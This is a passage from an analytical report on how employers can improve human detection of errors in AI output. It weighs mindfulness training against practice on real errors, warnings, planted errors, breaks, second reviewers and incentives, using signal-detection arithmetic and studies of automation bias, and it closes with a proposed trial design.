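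By contrast, *A Week of Meditation Boosts Prosociality* (2026) reports that a five-day mindfulness programme reduced racial discrimination in students' responses to written scenarios, but not other kinds of discrimination. Neither finding is a strong reason to adopt or avoid meditation for reviewers. A few people have unpleasant reactions to meditation, such as psychological distress, so employers should not make it compulsory.

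### Changing a decision after AI advice

*Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026), the study closest to the use of AI, measured self-reported mindfulness but did not train it. The 549 participants, all UK professionals, saw sales figures for four products and allocated a marketing budget. They then saw a recommendation from ChatGPT, and about 28% changed their decision.

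More mindful people were not clearly more or less likely to change their allocation (p = 0.83). The researchers had expected them to revise more often, reasoning that mindful people are less attached to their first idea.

Revising a decision is not the same as detecting an error. Suppose four people give a product 40% of the budget, and the AI system misreads a chart and recommends 60%:

- Ana trusts the recommendation and changes the share to 60%.
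- Ben spots the misreading, looks at the chart again and changes the share to 35%.
- Carla spots the misreading and keeps 40%.
- Dev doesn't read the recommendation and keeps 40%.

The study would have counted Ana and Ben as revising and Carla and Dev as not revising, although only Ben and Carla caught the error. Mindfulness could make people much better at spotting bad advice without changing the share who revise. The researchers neither varied whether the AI's advice was right nor measured whether decisions improved, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from their data. They acknowledge this and warn against treating revision as acceptance of the advice.

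They also report that the link between mindfulness and revision depended on how confident people were in their own creativity. Greater mindfulness was associated with more frequent revision among less confident people and less frequent revision among more confident people, but neither trend was statistically significant on its own.

The published statistics are another reason for caution, because they don't match the model the paper describes. That model has two outcomes, revising or not, and a reported residual deviance (a measure of how badly a model fits) of 862. A model that gave all 549 people the same 28% chance of revising would have a deviance of about 655, and adding information about them could only lower it. A deviance of 862 is plausible for a model with three outcomes (raising, lowering or keeping the allocation), so the reported coefficients may not describe revision as a whole.

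### The argument for mindful use of AI

David Creswell, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks mindfulness would help people use AI well. Equa's *The Mindfulness Skill Behind Working Well With AI* summarises the argument he made in a webinar. He is Equa's co-founder and chief science officer and says he is working with a new meditation app, so he has a professional and probably a financial interest in the conclusion.

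His argument starts from metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Meditators practise it whenever they notice a thought or feeling without reacting to it, which Creswell compares to lifting a weight at the gym. AI users need metacognition to work out what they want, refine their requests, judge the output, and decide whether to use AI at all. He thinks many people fail at judging the output because they assume the system knows more than they do, and that meditation would help them notice and resist that assumption.

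AI users plausibly need metacognition. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that people have to evaluate both the system's accuracy and their own expertise. Its two experiments, with 200 and 300 people who wrote event plans, examined how confidence affects the use of AI advice and how the advice affects confidence. They did not test whether mindfulness training changes either.

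Creswell also cites brain research showing that people who judge their own performance more accurately tend to have more grey matter at the front of the prefrontal cortex, and that damage there can impair those judgements without making people worse at the task itself. This suggests that the ability to judge one's own performance is partly separate from the ability to do the task. The research does not show that meditation improves these judgements, or that any improvement would carry over to checking AI output.

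The other speaker, David Rock of the NeuroLeadership Institute, cited human resources managers who told his institute that only about 5% of their employees did better work with AI without harming their mental health. When Rock asks what those employees are like, managers describe them as highly mindful or metacognitive. But managers may describe any successful employee as thoughtful, and their impressions cannot show that meditation made anyone successful.

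Creswell accepts that nobody has yet tested whether meditation helps people use AI better, though he believes it would. There still appears to be no published randomised trial of whether mindfulness training makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice or more likely to find errors in AI output.

His argument is most convincing when the reviewer has some sign that something is wrong. An analyst might notice that they are approving figures quickly because they want to go home, or that they feel uneasy about a number but have deferred to the AI. Someone who has practised observing such feelings may be more likely to stop and open the report.

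Many errors give no such warning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, participants who failed to fix a hidden defect were usually confident in their solution. If they had paid attention to their own state of mind, they would mostly have noticed that confidence. They would have needed a better test of the code to discover that it was misplaced.

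## Practice on real errors and changes to the review work

An employer with 20 hours to spare per reviewer could use them for practice on real errors instead of a mindfulness course. An analyst could check old spreadsheets with known errors and then find out which ones they missed. This practice shares almost every step with the real work, so it needs little or no far transfer. The employer could also change the work itself, for example by adding breaks or a second reviewer. An employer considering attention training would have to compare it with these options as well as with doing nothing.

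### Meeting failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an automated system more carefully after seeing it fail. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. Students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds.

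All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, it missed two faults and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | Only told about failures | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge checks per minute with no alarm on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
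| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

With only about ten students in each group, these percentages are rough, but the gap at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who had experienced missed alarms learned that something could be wrong even when the aid raised no alarm. But they did not learn to doubt its diagnoses, and they accepted the wrong one as often as the other students did.

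The same could happen with a spreadsheet in which the AI system colours doubtful figures amber. An analyst who practises on wrong figures that the system failed to colour may start reading the uncoloured cells more carefully and so make fewer omission errors. They may still accept the system's bad replacements, though, and so make just as many commission errors.

The advantage disappeared at the second missed alarm, apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from one real failure. The analyst may not learn on the job this way, because they may never hear about a wrong figure that they let pass, whereas a fault on the simulated spacecraft soon pushed the gauges out of range. Practice with feedback could therefore matter more for the analyst than it did for these students.

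In a companion experiment from the same year, also with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training instead of missed alarms. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but about a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

#### How long the lesson lasts

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran a larger experiment on the same simulation with 88 students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Every student received a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

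| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The combined result favours exposure to failure, but almost all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups were nearly level. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, but they are not evidence that it lasted. Manzey and colleagues argue that it did last, because students who had seen a failure kept checking 97% of the necessary gauges over two hours, compared with 92% for the others. The students who had seen a failure also slowly regained their trust in the aid.

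The researchers also stopped the simulation to ask students what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary gauges. The other five had looked at all of them, but four could not correctly report the readings. The fifth remembered everything and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Attention training might help the four who looked at the gauges but didn't take in the readings. Exposure to failures more obviously addresses the six who skipped gauges. In this tiny sample, the two kinds of training would address different mistakes, so a firm might want both.

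Sauer and colleagues (2016) tested people a week after training, which is closer to how a firm would do it. Their 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the test, those whose aid had missed faults in training were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the session. A reviewer's practice set should therefore contain every kind of error the firm worries about, including wrong years, wrong units, restated figures and bad suggestions, because practice on one kind could leave people unprepared for the others.

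All of these experiments used students and a rule-based aid on a simulated spacecraft. The closest evidence from AI review is the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results. That study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Warnings

A warning takes seconds to read, so it would be the best option if it worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended answers that were right for 50 of the 60 samples and always wrong for one kind, in which the two colours were split 60 to 40.

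| Experiment and warning | Followed wrong advice, warned | Followed wrong advice, not warned |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 35% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. In the first, people in every group rejected only 1 to 2% of the correct recommendations, so the warning led people to reject a larger share of the wrong ones with hardly any extra false alarms. Another group, told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, followed wrong advice 20% of the time, a rate between those of the other two groups but not clearly different from either.

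The third experiment repeated the second, and the warning had almost no benefit while people had the AI's help. People who had no AI misjudged the same samples only 4% of the time, so the AI's advice was causing most of the mistakes made by people who had it.

In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, people who had received a warning made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who had not. Vicente and Matute treat this as a benefit because only the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never had AI help. But testing whether the warning helped requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and the difference between them was not significant.

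Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that millions of people see. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and, after each diagnosis, showed them an argument for the alternative, attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed about 16% of their diagnoses with the warning on the screen and 15% without it. Because they rarely changed their diagnoses even without the warning, it could not have reduced the changes by much. Both diagnoses in each case were also designed to be defensible, so the trial did not measure whether students caught errors.

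A longer explanation may do more. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) used a flight simulation to train people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, the opposite of what Bahner's team found for missed alarms. A plausible reason is that seeing a piece of advice reminds people to check it, whereas nothing on the screen reminds them to look for a problem the system has missed.

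### Teaching people how language models fail

Reviewers can be taught where a particular model tends to go wrong so that they can check those places more carefully. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a way to automate this teaching. A program finds groups of questions on which the AI does badly, a language model describes each group, and users study the descriptions. The lessons made people more accurate when an image-recognition system helped them, but not when a language model helped them answer multiple-choice questions.

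Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the measure was part of the problem, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, then had them study its strengths and weaknesses and judge the same questions again. Eighteen of the participants improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

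The study had no control group, used the same questions both times, and drew participants from the researchers' own circle, so the measured gain probably overstates the real one. Some lessons also made participants less accurate. Accuracy on questions about machine learning fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that they didn't fit. Participants learned when to be suspicious, which is useful, but they never saw the model's answers, so the test did not measure whether they could find errors in them.

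Even a perfect lesson can only help with errors that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills on which a model failed at least one problem in three. They found one such skill for GPT-4o, which accounted for 11% of its errors, and five for the older GPT-3.5, which together accounted for 38%. A reviewer who had learned to catch GPT-4o's errors on that one skill would get no help with the other 89%. The firm would also need new lessons whenever it changed models.

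Broader teaching may stay useful for longer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a study of 116 students that tested a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Afterwards, students did a science task with a language model and a set of suggested prompts. Students who took the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, a smaller share than the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They also judged the correctness of the model's answers more accurately.

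This is some of the most direct evidence that brief teaching can improve people's judgement of AI output. It remains unclear whether the students got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just became more suspicious, since suspicion also raises accuracy when many of the answers are wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who were offered advice without these errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians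 Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the advice.

Doctors in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. This does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Planted errors

The benefits of practice before the job starts may wear off, but a firm can also build practice into the job. Airports have done this since the late 1990s with threat image projection, which adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system tells screeners that the threat was fictional if they flag the bag, and reports the miss if they let it pass.

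The firm would replace some of the correct figures the analyst reviews with wrong ones, keep a list of the changes, and restore the originals after the review. The analyst would find out straight away whether they had caught each planted error. This makes errors more common, gives the analyst practice with feedback, and lets the firm estimate the share of errors the analyst catches.

Raising the prevalence of errors should mainly make the analyst more willing to flag figures. Suppose the firm plants 30 errors in the sheet of 500, so that 50 figures are wrong instead of 20. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for an analyst with a d′ of 1.81 falls from 0.48 to −0.06. An analyst who adjusted fully would catch about 17 of the 20 real errors instead of 13, but would raise about 89 false alarms instead of 40. Someone would have to check the 49 extra false alarms, and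 the analyst would also spend time on the planted errors. If the feedback also taught the analyst what errors look like, d′ would rise, and the analyst could catch more errors with the same number of false alarms.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) got some of this benefit without planting errors all day. In their simulated baggage search, they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received full feedback. People then remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tried a burst with 125 newly trained airport screeners, who detected more of the rare targets after it than before. Every screener had the burst, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement. A firm could imitate this by having reviewers spend ten minutes each morning on an old spreadsheet in which half of the figures are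 wrong. No planted error could then reach a client.

#### When reviewers can recognise them

Planted errors do harm if they look different from real ones. Someone in a hurry will plant errors by swapping two digits, because this is easy to automate. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors like these but only 31% of those that depended on the reporting rules. A firm that planted only swapped digits could measure a hit rate of 82% and never learn that its reviewers were missing most of the rule errors.

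The feedback would also train the wrong habit. An analyst who gets credit for finding swapped digits will look for swapped digits, and may spend less time checking whether a figure belongs in the column. They may also notice patterns that give planted errors away, such as always appearing on Mondays or having a different number of decimal places. They can then score well while barely reading anything else.

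The best planted errors are therefore real ones that the same AI system made on earlier reports. Because someone had to catch them first, they under-represent the errors that are hardest to detect. Adding errors written by a specialist would help, at some expense. The firm should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, though not where, because people who discover secret tests may come to see the review as a trap.

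No published trial appears to have measured whether planted errors make people catch more of a language model's real mistakes. The equivalent effect in airport screening is also hard to measure, because real bombs are too rare to calculate a hit rate.

### Breaks and rotation

A half-hour break fully restored detection for Mackworth's watchers and required no skill or belief from them. Baggage screening offers better evidence about real work. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of airport data on fictional threats and found that screeners caught fewer of them in longer shifts when bags arrived quickly.

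European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues (2023) tested whether this limit is necessary by letting 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate stayed stable over the hour when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and caught fewer threats as time went on. Frequent breaks therefore seem most useful for reviewers who have to keep up with a queue, and may be less useful for an analyst who sets their own pace.

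William Helton and Paul Russell (2015) found in a laboratory vigilance task that complete rest restored performance better than switching to another task. Rotation has the advantage over rest that people keep doing useful work, but an analyst who switches from a spreadsheet to checking an AI-written contract probably gets little rest.

A five-minute rest after every half-hour of work takes up a seventh of the total time. Over a year, that adds up to far more than the 20 hours of a mindfulness course. None of these studies involved AI output, and breaks can only prevent misses caused by fatigue or lapses in attention.

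### A second reviewer

Two people who check the same spreadsheet separately will miss some, but not all, of the same errors. Suppose each has the analyst's hit rate of 0.70 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, and their mistakes are independent. The firm can act on a figure if either person flags it, or only if both do.

| | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 480 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 48 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
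| Two, act if either flags | 18 | 91 | 2.22 | −0.23 |
| Two, act only if both flag | 10 | 5 | 2.30 | 1.18 |

Both rules raise sensitivity, because two judgements contain more information than one. Acting on either flag finds four more errors but produces 43 more false alarms. The firm could instead ask a third person to settle the roughly 95 disagreements.

These figures are the best case. Two reviewers whose attention lapses at random will usually miss errors on different rows, so adding a second reviewer works well against inattention. But if neither reviewer knows the reporting rules, both will miss the same errors. If each catches 31% of such errors, two independent reviewers would catch 52% between them, but two who lacked the same knowledge might catch barely more than 31%. Pairing the analyst with an accountant would therefore work better than adding a second analyst.

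People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. In the flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to overlook problems that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong directives. Those crews worked together, so their judgements were not independent. A firm that uses two reviewers should keep each from seeing the other's flags, though it will pay for the review twice. The AI experiments by Beck's, Dissanayake's and Grunde-McLaughlin's teams all studied people working alone, so they cannot show how much a second reviewer would help.

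### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who works out an answer before seeing the AI system's is more likely to notice an error, such as 421 entered for 412. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these "cognitive forcing" designs led people to follow a smaller share of the wrong advice than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

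A later test suggests that the effect is partly a shift in criterion. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so they would catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. They took no longer overall. The medical students in Kıyak's trial also decided first, and they rarely changed their minds afterwards. The researchers think people usually change their minds more often when given advice, but the trial had no group that saw ChatGPT's answer first.

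Deciding first would require the analyst to find all 500 figures without help, so the AI system would save no time. The firm could require it for a random sample of 25 figures, but with 4% of the figures wrong, that sample would contain only one error on average. The method suits reviews with a few important judgements, such as whether a court decision supports a claim.

An easier change is to put the evidence next to the answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. If each figure in the spreadsheet linked to the page it came from, the analyst could check it in seconds and would have less reason to skip the check.

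### Higher stakes for the reviewer

If reviewers miss errors because they aren't trying, a firm could make them care more about the result. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Financial incentives have had less effect. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers decided first, then saw a prediction from a simple AI classifier, which was wrong about half the time. One group received fixed pay. The other started each set of reviews with a possible bonus and lost part of it for every mistake, 80 cents out of $2 in the high-stakes set and 10 cents out of $1 in the low-stakes set.

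Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improved the use of AI advice. On high-stakes reviews, the bonus group switched to correct advice more often than the fixed-pay group, though the effect was very small. The bonus group was no better at resisting wrong advice, which is the skill needed to catch errors. On low-stakes reviews, it resisted wrong advice less often than the fixed-pay group. Overall accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% without it, about the accuracy expected from guessing.

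A firm that penalises mistakes on revenue figures might therefore get less careful work on headcount. The penalties also set the reviewers' criterion, which is how much evidence they need before flagging an error. Reviewers who lose money for each missed error but nothing for a false alarm have an incentive to flag too much. They have a reason to flag too little if they hear complaints about false alarms sooner than they learn of missed errors.

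Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus in their emissions study. In both cases the sums were small and the sessions short, so neither result rules out an effect of real responsibility at work. But a bonus will not help people catch rule errors if they don't know the reporting rules, unless they learn the rules to earn it.

### Sending fewer items for review

The firm could also have the analyst check only the most doubtful figures. This saves time, makes errors more common among the figures the analyst checks, and gives fatigue less time to build up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more of an AI agent's actions arrive for approval. The simulated system let the fewest dangerous actions through when it sent the reviewer only some of the actions. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and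 no people took part, so the simulation does not show how much review would work best at a real firm.

Any errors among the unreviewed figures will get through. Suppose the system sends the analyst 200 of the 500 figures, and these include 16 of the 20 errors. At the old hit rate of 0.70, the analyst would catch about 11 errors, compared with 14 when reviewing all 500 figures. To match the old total, they would have to catch 88% of the errors they see, though the review would take less than half the time.

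Whether that is realistic depends on how well the system can identify the figures it is likely to get wrong. Language models can give wrong answers with high confidence, and a figure copied correctly from the wrong year may look no more doubtful than a correct one. If the selected figures included only 12 of the errors, even a reviewer who never missed anything would catch fewer than the analyst does now.

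## What a gain in attention would be worth, and how to test for it

To compare attention training with breaks, practice on real errors or a second reviewer, an employer needs to measure all the gains in the same unit, most usefully errors caught. Trials of attention training report gains in standard deviations, so converting them to errors caught requires assumptions. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

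### From an effect size to errors caught

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of which contain an error, with the analyst's hit rate of 0.70 and false-alarm rate of 0.10. The reviewer catches 14 errors and wrongly flags 98 correct outputs. Suppose also that sensitivity (d′) varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that training raises it by a Hedges' g of 0.2, which is between the pooled estimates of 0.12 and 0.29 for attention tests. This generously assumes that the whole gain on attention tests carries over to review work.

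The reviewer's d′ then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, from 1.81 to 1.91. If the criterion (c) stays at 0.38, the hit rate becomes 0.717 and the false-alarm rate 0.092. The table compares this with two other changes.

| Change | Extra errors caught, of 20 | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training raises d′ by 0.10 | 0.3 | −8 |
| The reviewer's c moves to zero | 2.3 | +82 |
| A second reviewer, with independent mistakes, also checks everything, and either can flag | 4.2 | +88 |

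Training would catch one more error in roughly every 2,900 outputs. Moving the criterion would catch almost seven times as many extra errors, but would add 35 false alarms for each one. Training is the only change in the table that reduces both missed errors and false alarms.

The assumed spread of 0.5 in d′ is plausible. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, targets appeared in one display in ten, and 141 people found an average of 40% of them. The reported standard error implies that individual hit rates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If everyone had a similar false-alarm rate, that would be about 0.55 in d′, though some of this spread is measurement noise.

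The hit rate of 0.70 may be too high. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, including 26 planted errors. Their ratings distinguished planted errors from sound scores with an accuracy equivalent to a d′ of about 1.04 in the simple model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

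The starting level makes little difference to the value of training. If c stays fixed, raising d′ by 0.10 raises the hit rate by at most two percentage points, wherever the reviewer starts. A reviewer who began at 0.30 would also catch about 0.3 more errors out of 20.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

The second reviewer's 4.2 extra errors are a best case, because people often miss the same things. Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have a similar problem, since one mistake by an operator can make the next more likely. Their standard method, known as THERP, dates from 1983. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its rule for failures as a single equation. Applied to two reviewers, it becomes:

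chance that the second misses an error the first missed = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the second reviewer's usual miss rate, 0.30, and a is the degree of dependence. The second reviewer catches 4.2 × (1 − a) extra errors.

| Dependence | a | Chance that the second reviewer also misses | Extra errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 4.2 |
| Low | 5% | 34% | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 14% | 40% | 3.6 |
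| High | 50% | 65% | 2.1 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The method's original values for *a* had no documented basis. Yang and Park's estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, ranged from 20% to 100%, but each was based on only one or two double failures.

Breast screening provides much better data. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's decisions. If either flagged a mammogram, the woman had further tests. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Both missed 168, of which 162 were found between screenings and six after radiographers raised concerns.

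The first reader's hit rate was therefore 71%, almost the same as the illustrative reviewer's. If the two readers' misses had been independent, a second reader with the same hit rate would have found about 178 more cancers. The second reader actually found 46% of that number. Applying the same percentage to our second reviewer would reduce the 4.2 extra errors found to 1.9. This probably overstates how much the readers' misses overlap, because some of the 162 cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening.

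False alarms overlapped even more. The second reader added 530 to the first reader's 2,312, but would have added about 2,260 if the two had decided independently. With the same overlap, our second reviewer would add about 21 false alarms instead of 88. When reviewers tend to agree, a second check catches fewer additional errors but also adds fewer false alarms.

Independence also depends on what the second reviewer can see. In Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers could see the first reader's opinion, although they tried not to look at it beforehand. Referring every woman flagged by either reader would have raised the share of cancers caught only from 63.9% to 68.8%. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data on 1.1 million women, found that second readers were more likely to flag a mammogram when they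 could see that the first reader had done so.

Larger gains are possible. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a British lung-screening trial in which radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% when they also had the radiographers' findings. False positives also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per case.

#### Which misses overlap

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people search the same displays twice for a letter T among Ls. When the letters were clear, misses were almost entirely random, and people missed different Ts each time. When some letters were faint, people often missed the same ones again. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, make a similar distinction for nuclear operators. Another error is more likely than usual after a misunderstanding, but not after a slip or lapse.

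A firm that already has two independent reviewers would gain less from attention training, since the training would also target lapses. If training raised both reviewers' hit rates to 0.717, together they would catch only 0.2 more errors out of 20.

The second reviewer could also be an AI system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so the systems did not all miss the same errors. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a firm cannot tell from this study how much extra work such a reviewer would create.

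### The most that training could recover

Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.65 during a session. Training that prevented the decline would add 15 points at the end of the session, but less on average. If the rate falls steadily throughout, the average gain is 7.5 points, or 1.5 more errors caught out of 20. If the whole decline happens in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, the average gain is about 13 points, or 2.6 more errors caught.

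Actual training would probably achieve much less. For example, the eight-hour course for soldiers made no detectable difference to the decline in accuracy during the test. And if detection falls because reviewers adopt a stricter criterion for flagging errors, preventing the fall would also bring back the false alarms it avoids.

Lapses in attention may cause more misses than earlier research on rare targets had suggested. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After 25% of the displays, participants said whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else.

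Dewis and colleagues found that people missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and that on displays with a target, their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the researchers' model comparisons, rarity explained little once they had accounted for mind wandering, but they conclude that rarity probably still has some direct effect.

This is the best evidence so far that attention training could help people find rare errors. But participants responded before reporting whether their minds had wandered, so knowing they had answered carelessly may have led some to say they had drifted off. The targets were also easy to recognise.

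### When training would pay

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, the reviewer starts out inattentive for 20% of outputs and passes all of them, like the analyst in the earlier example.

| Assumption changed | Extra errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | −8 |
| Only a quarter of the gain carries over to review | 0.1 | −2 |
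| Reviewers' d′ has a standard deviation of 1.0 | 0.7 | −16 |
| Training gives a g of 0.5 | 0.8 | −20 |
| 200 of the outputs contain errors | 3.4 | −7 |
| Training halves lapses, from 20% to 10% of outputs | 1.4 | +10 |

Suppose checking an output takes one minute. A reviewer who spends 20 hours in mindfulness classes could have checked 1,200 outputs in that time and caught about 17 errors. If the training helped the reviewer catch an extra 0.3 errors per 1,000 outputs, it would make up for those 17 after about 49,000 outputs. That is more than 800 hours of checking, or over five months of full-time work.

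The benefit might not last that long. In the trials of mindfulness and work performance, the estimated effect on task performance was almost zero 5 to 24 weeks after the programme.

Fewer false alarms could help training break even sooner. If each one takes five minutes to settle, eight fewer per 1,000 outputs would save about 40 minutes. If reviewers spent that time checking more outputs, training would break even after about 18,000 outputs, or 300 hours.

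Training therefore makes the most sense for people who review all day, especially if errors are common or false alarms are expensive. An analyst who checks one spreadsheet of 500 figures a month would catch about two more errors a year, even if the benefit never faded.

### The missing trial

A trial could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. It should recruit people who already review AI output for a living and randomly assign each of them to one of four groups:

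| Group | What comparing it with attention training would show |
|---|---|
| Attention training | |
| Another programme of equal length and appeal | Whether any benefit comes from training attention |
| Practice on known AI errors, for the same number of hours | Whether the firm could use the time better |
| Usual work | Whether the training is better than doing nothing |

A matched programme is feasible for working professionals. In the pilot trial *Brief mindfulness coaching enhances selective attention in medical scientists*, both groups rated their experience equally highly.

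#### Planting the errors

Each reviewer would check 1,000 outputs that specialists had already verified, with 20 planted errors among them, so the researchers would know whether each flag was right. Reviewers should get no feedback during the test, and the errors should include kinds the practice group had not practised on.

Planting far more errors would shorten the test, but it would also change how people review. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) planted extra targets in a simulated screening task, raising the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with double screening, this made people more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that it improved d′.

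Reviewers might also paste the outputs into another AI system and copy its verdicts. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) that a test which allows AI may measure the AI instead of the person. The trial should either forbid such help or give every group the same tool and record its use. All outputs under review should come from the same version of the AI system, because a new version may make different errors.

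#### What to measure

The researchers should publicly register three main outcomes in advance: d′, c, and the change in hit rate from the start of a session to the end. They need both d′ and c because, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* argues, similar overall performance can hide a change in people's criterion. Each reviewer should see the planted errors in a different random order, so that the hardest ones don't all come at the end.

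To find out whether training works by reducing lapses in attention, the researchers could occasionally ask reviewers whether their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues suspect that such questions refocus attention, so the researchers should ask only a random half of each group. Everyone should retake the test about six months later, with new outputs and the same mix of errors.

### How many reviewers it would need

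Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% two-sided threshold for significance. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

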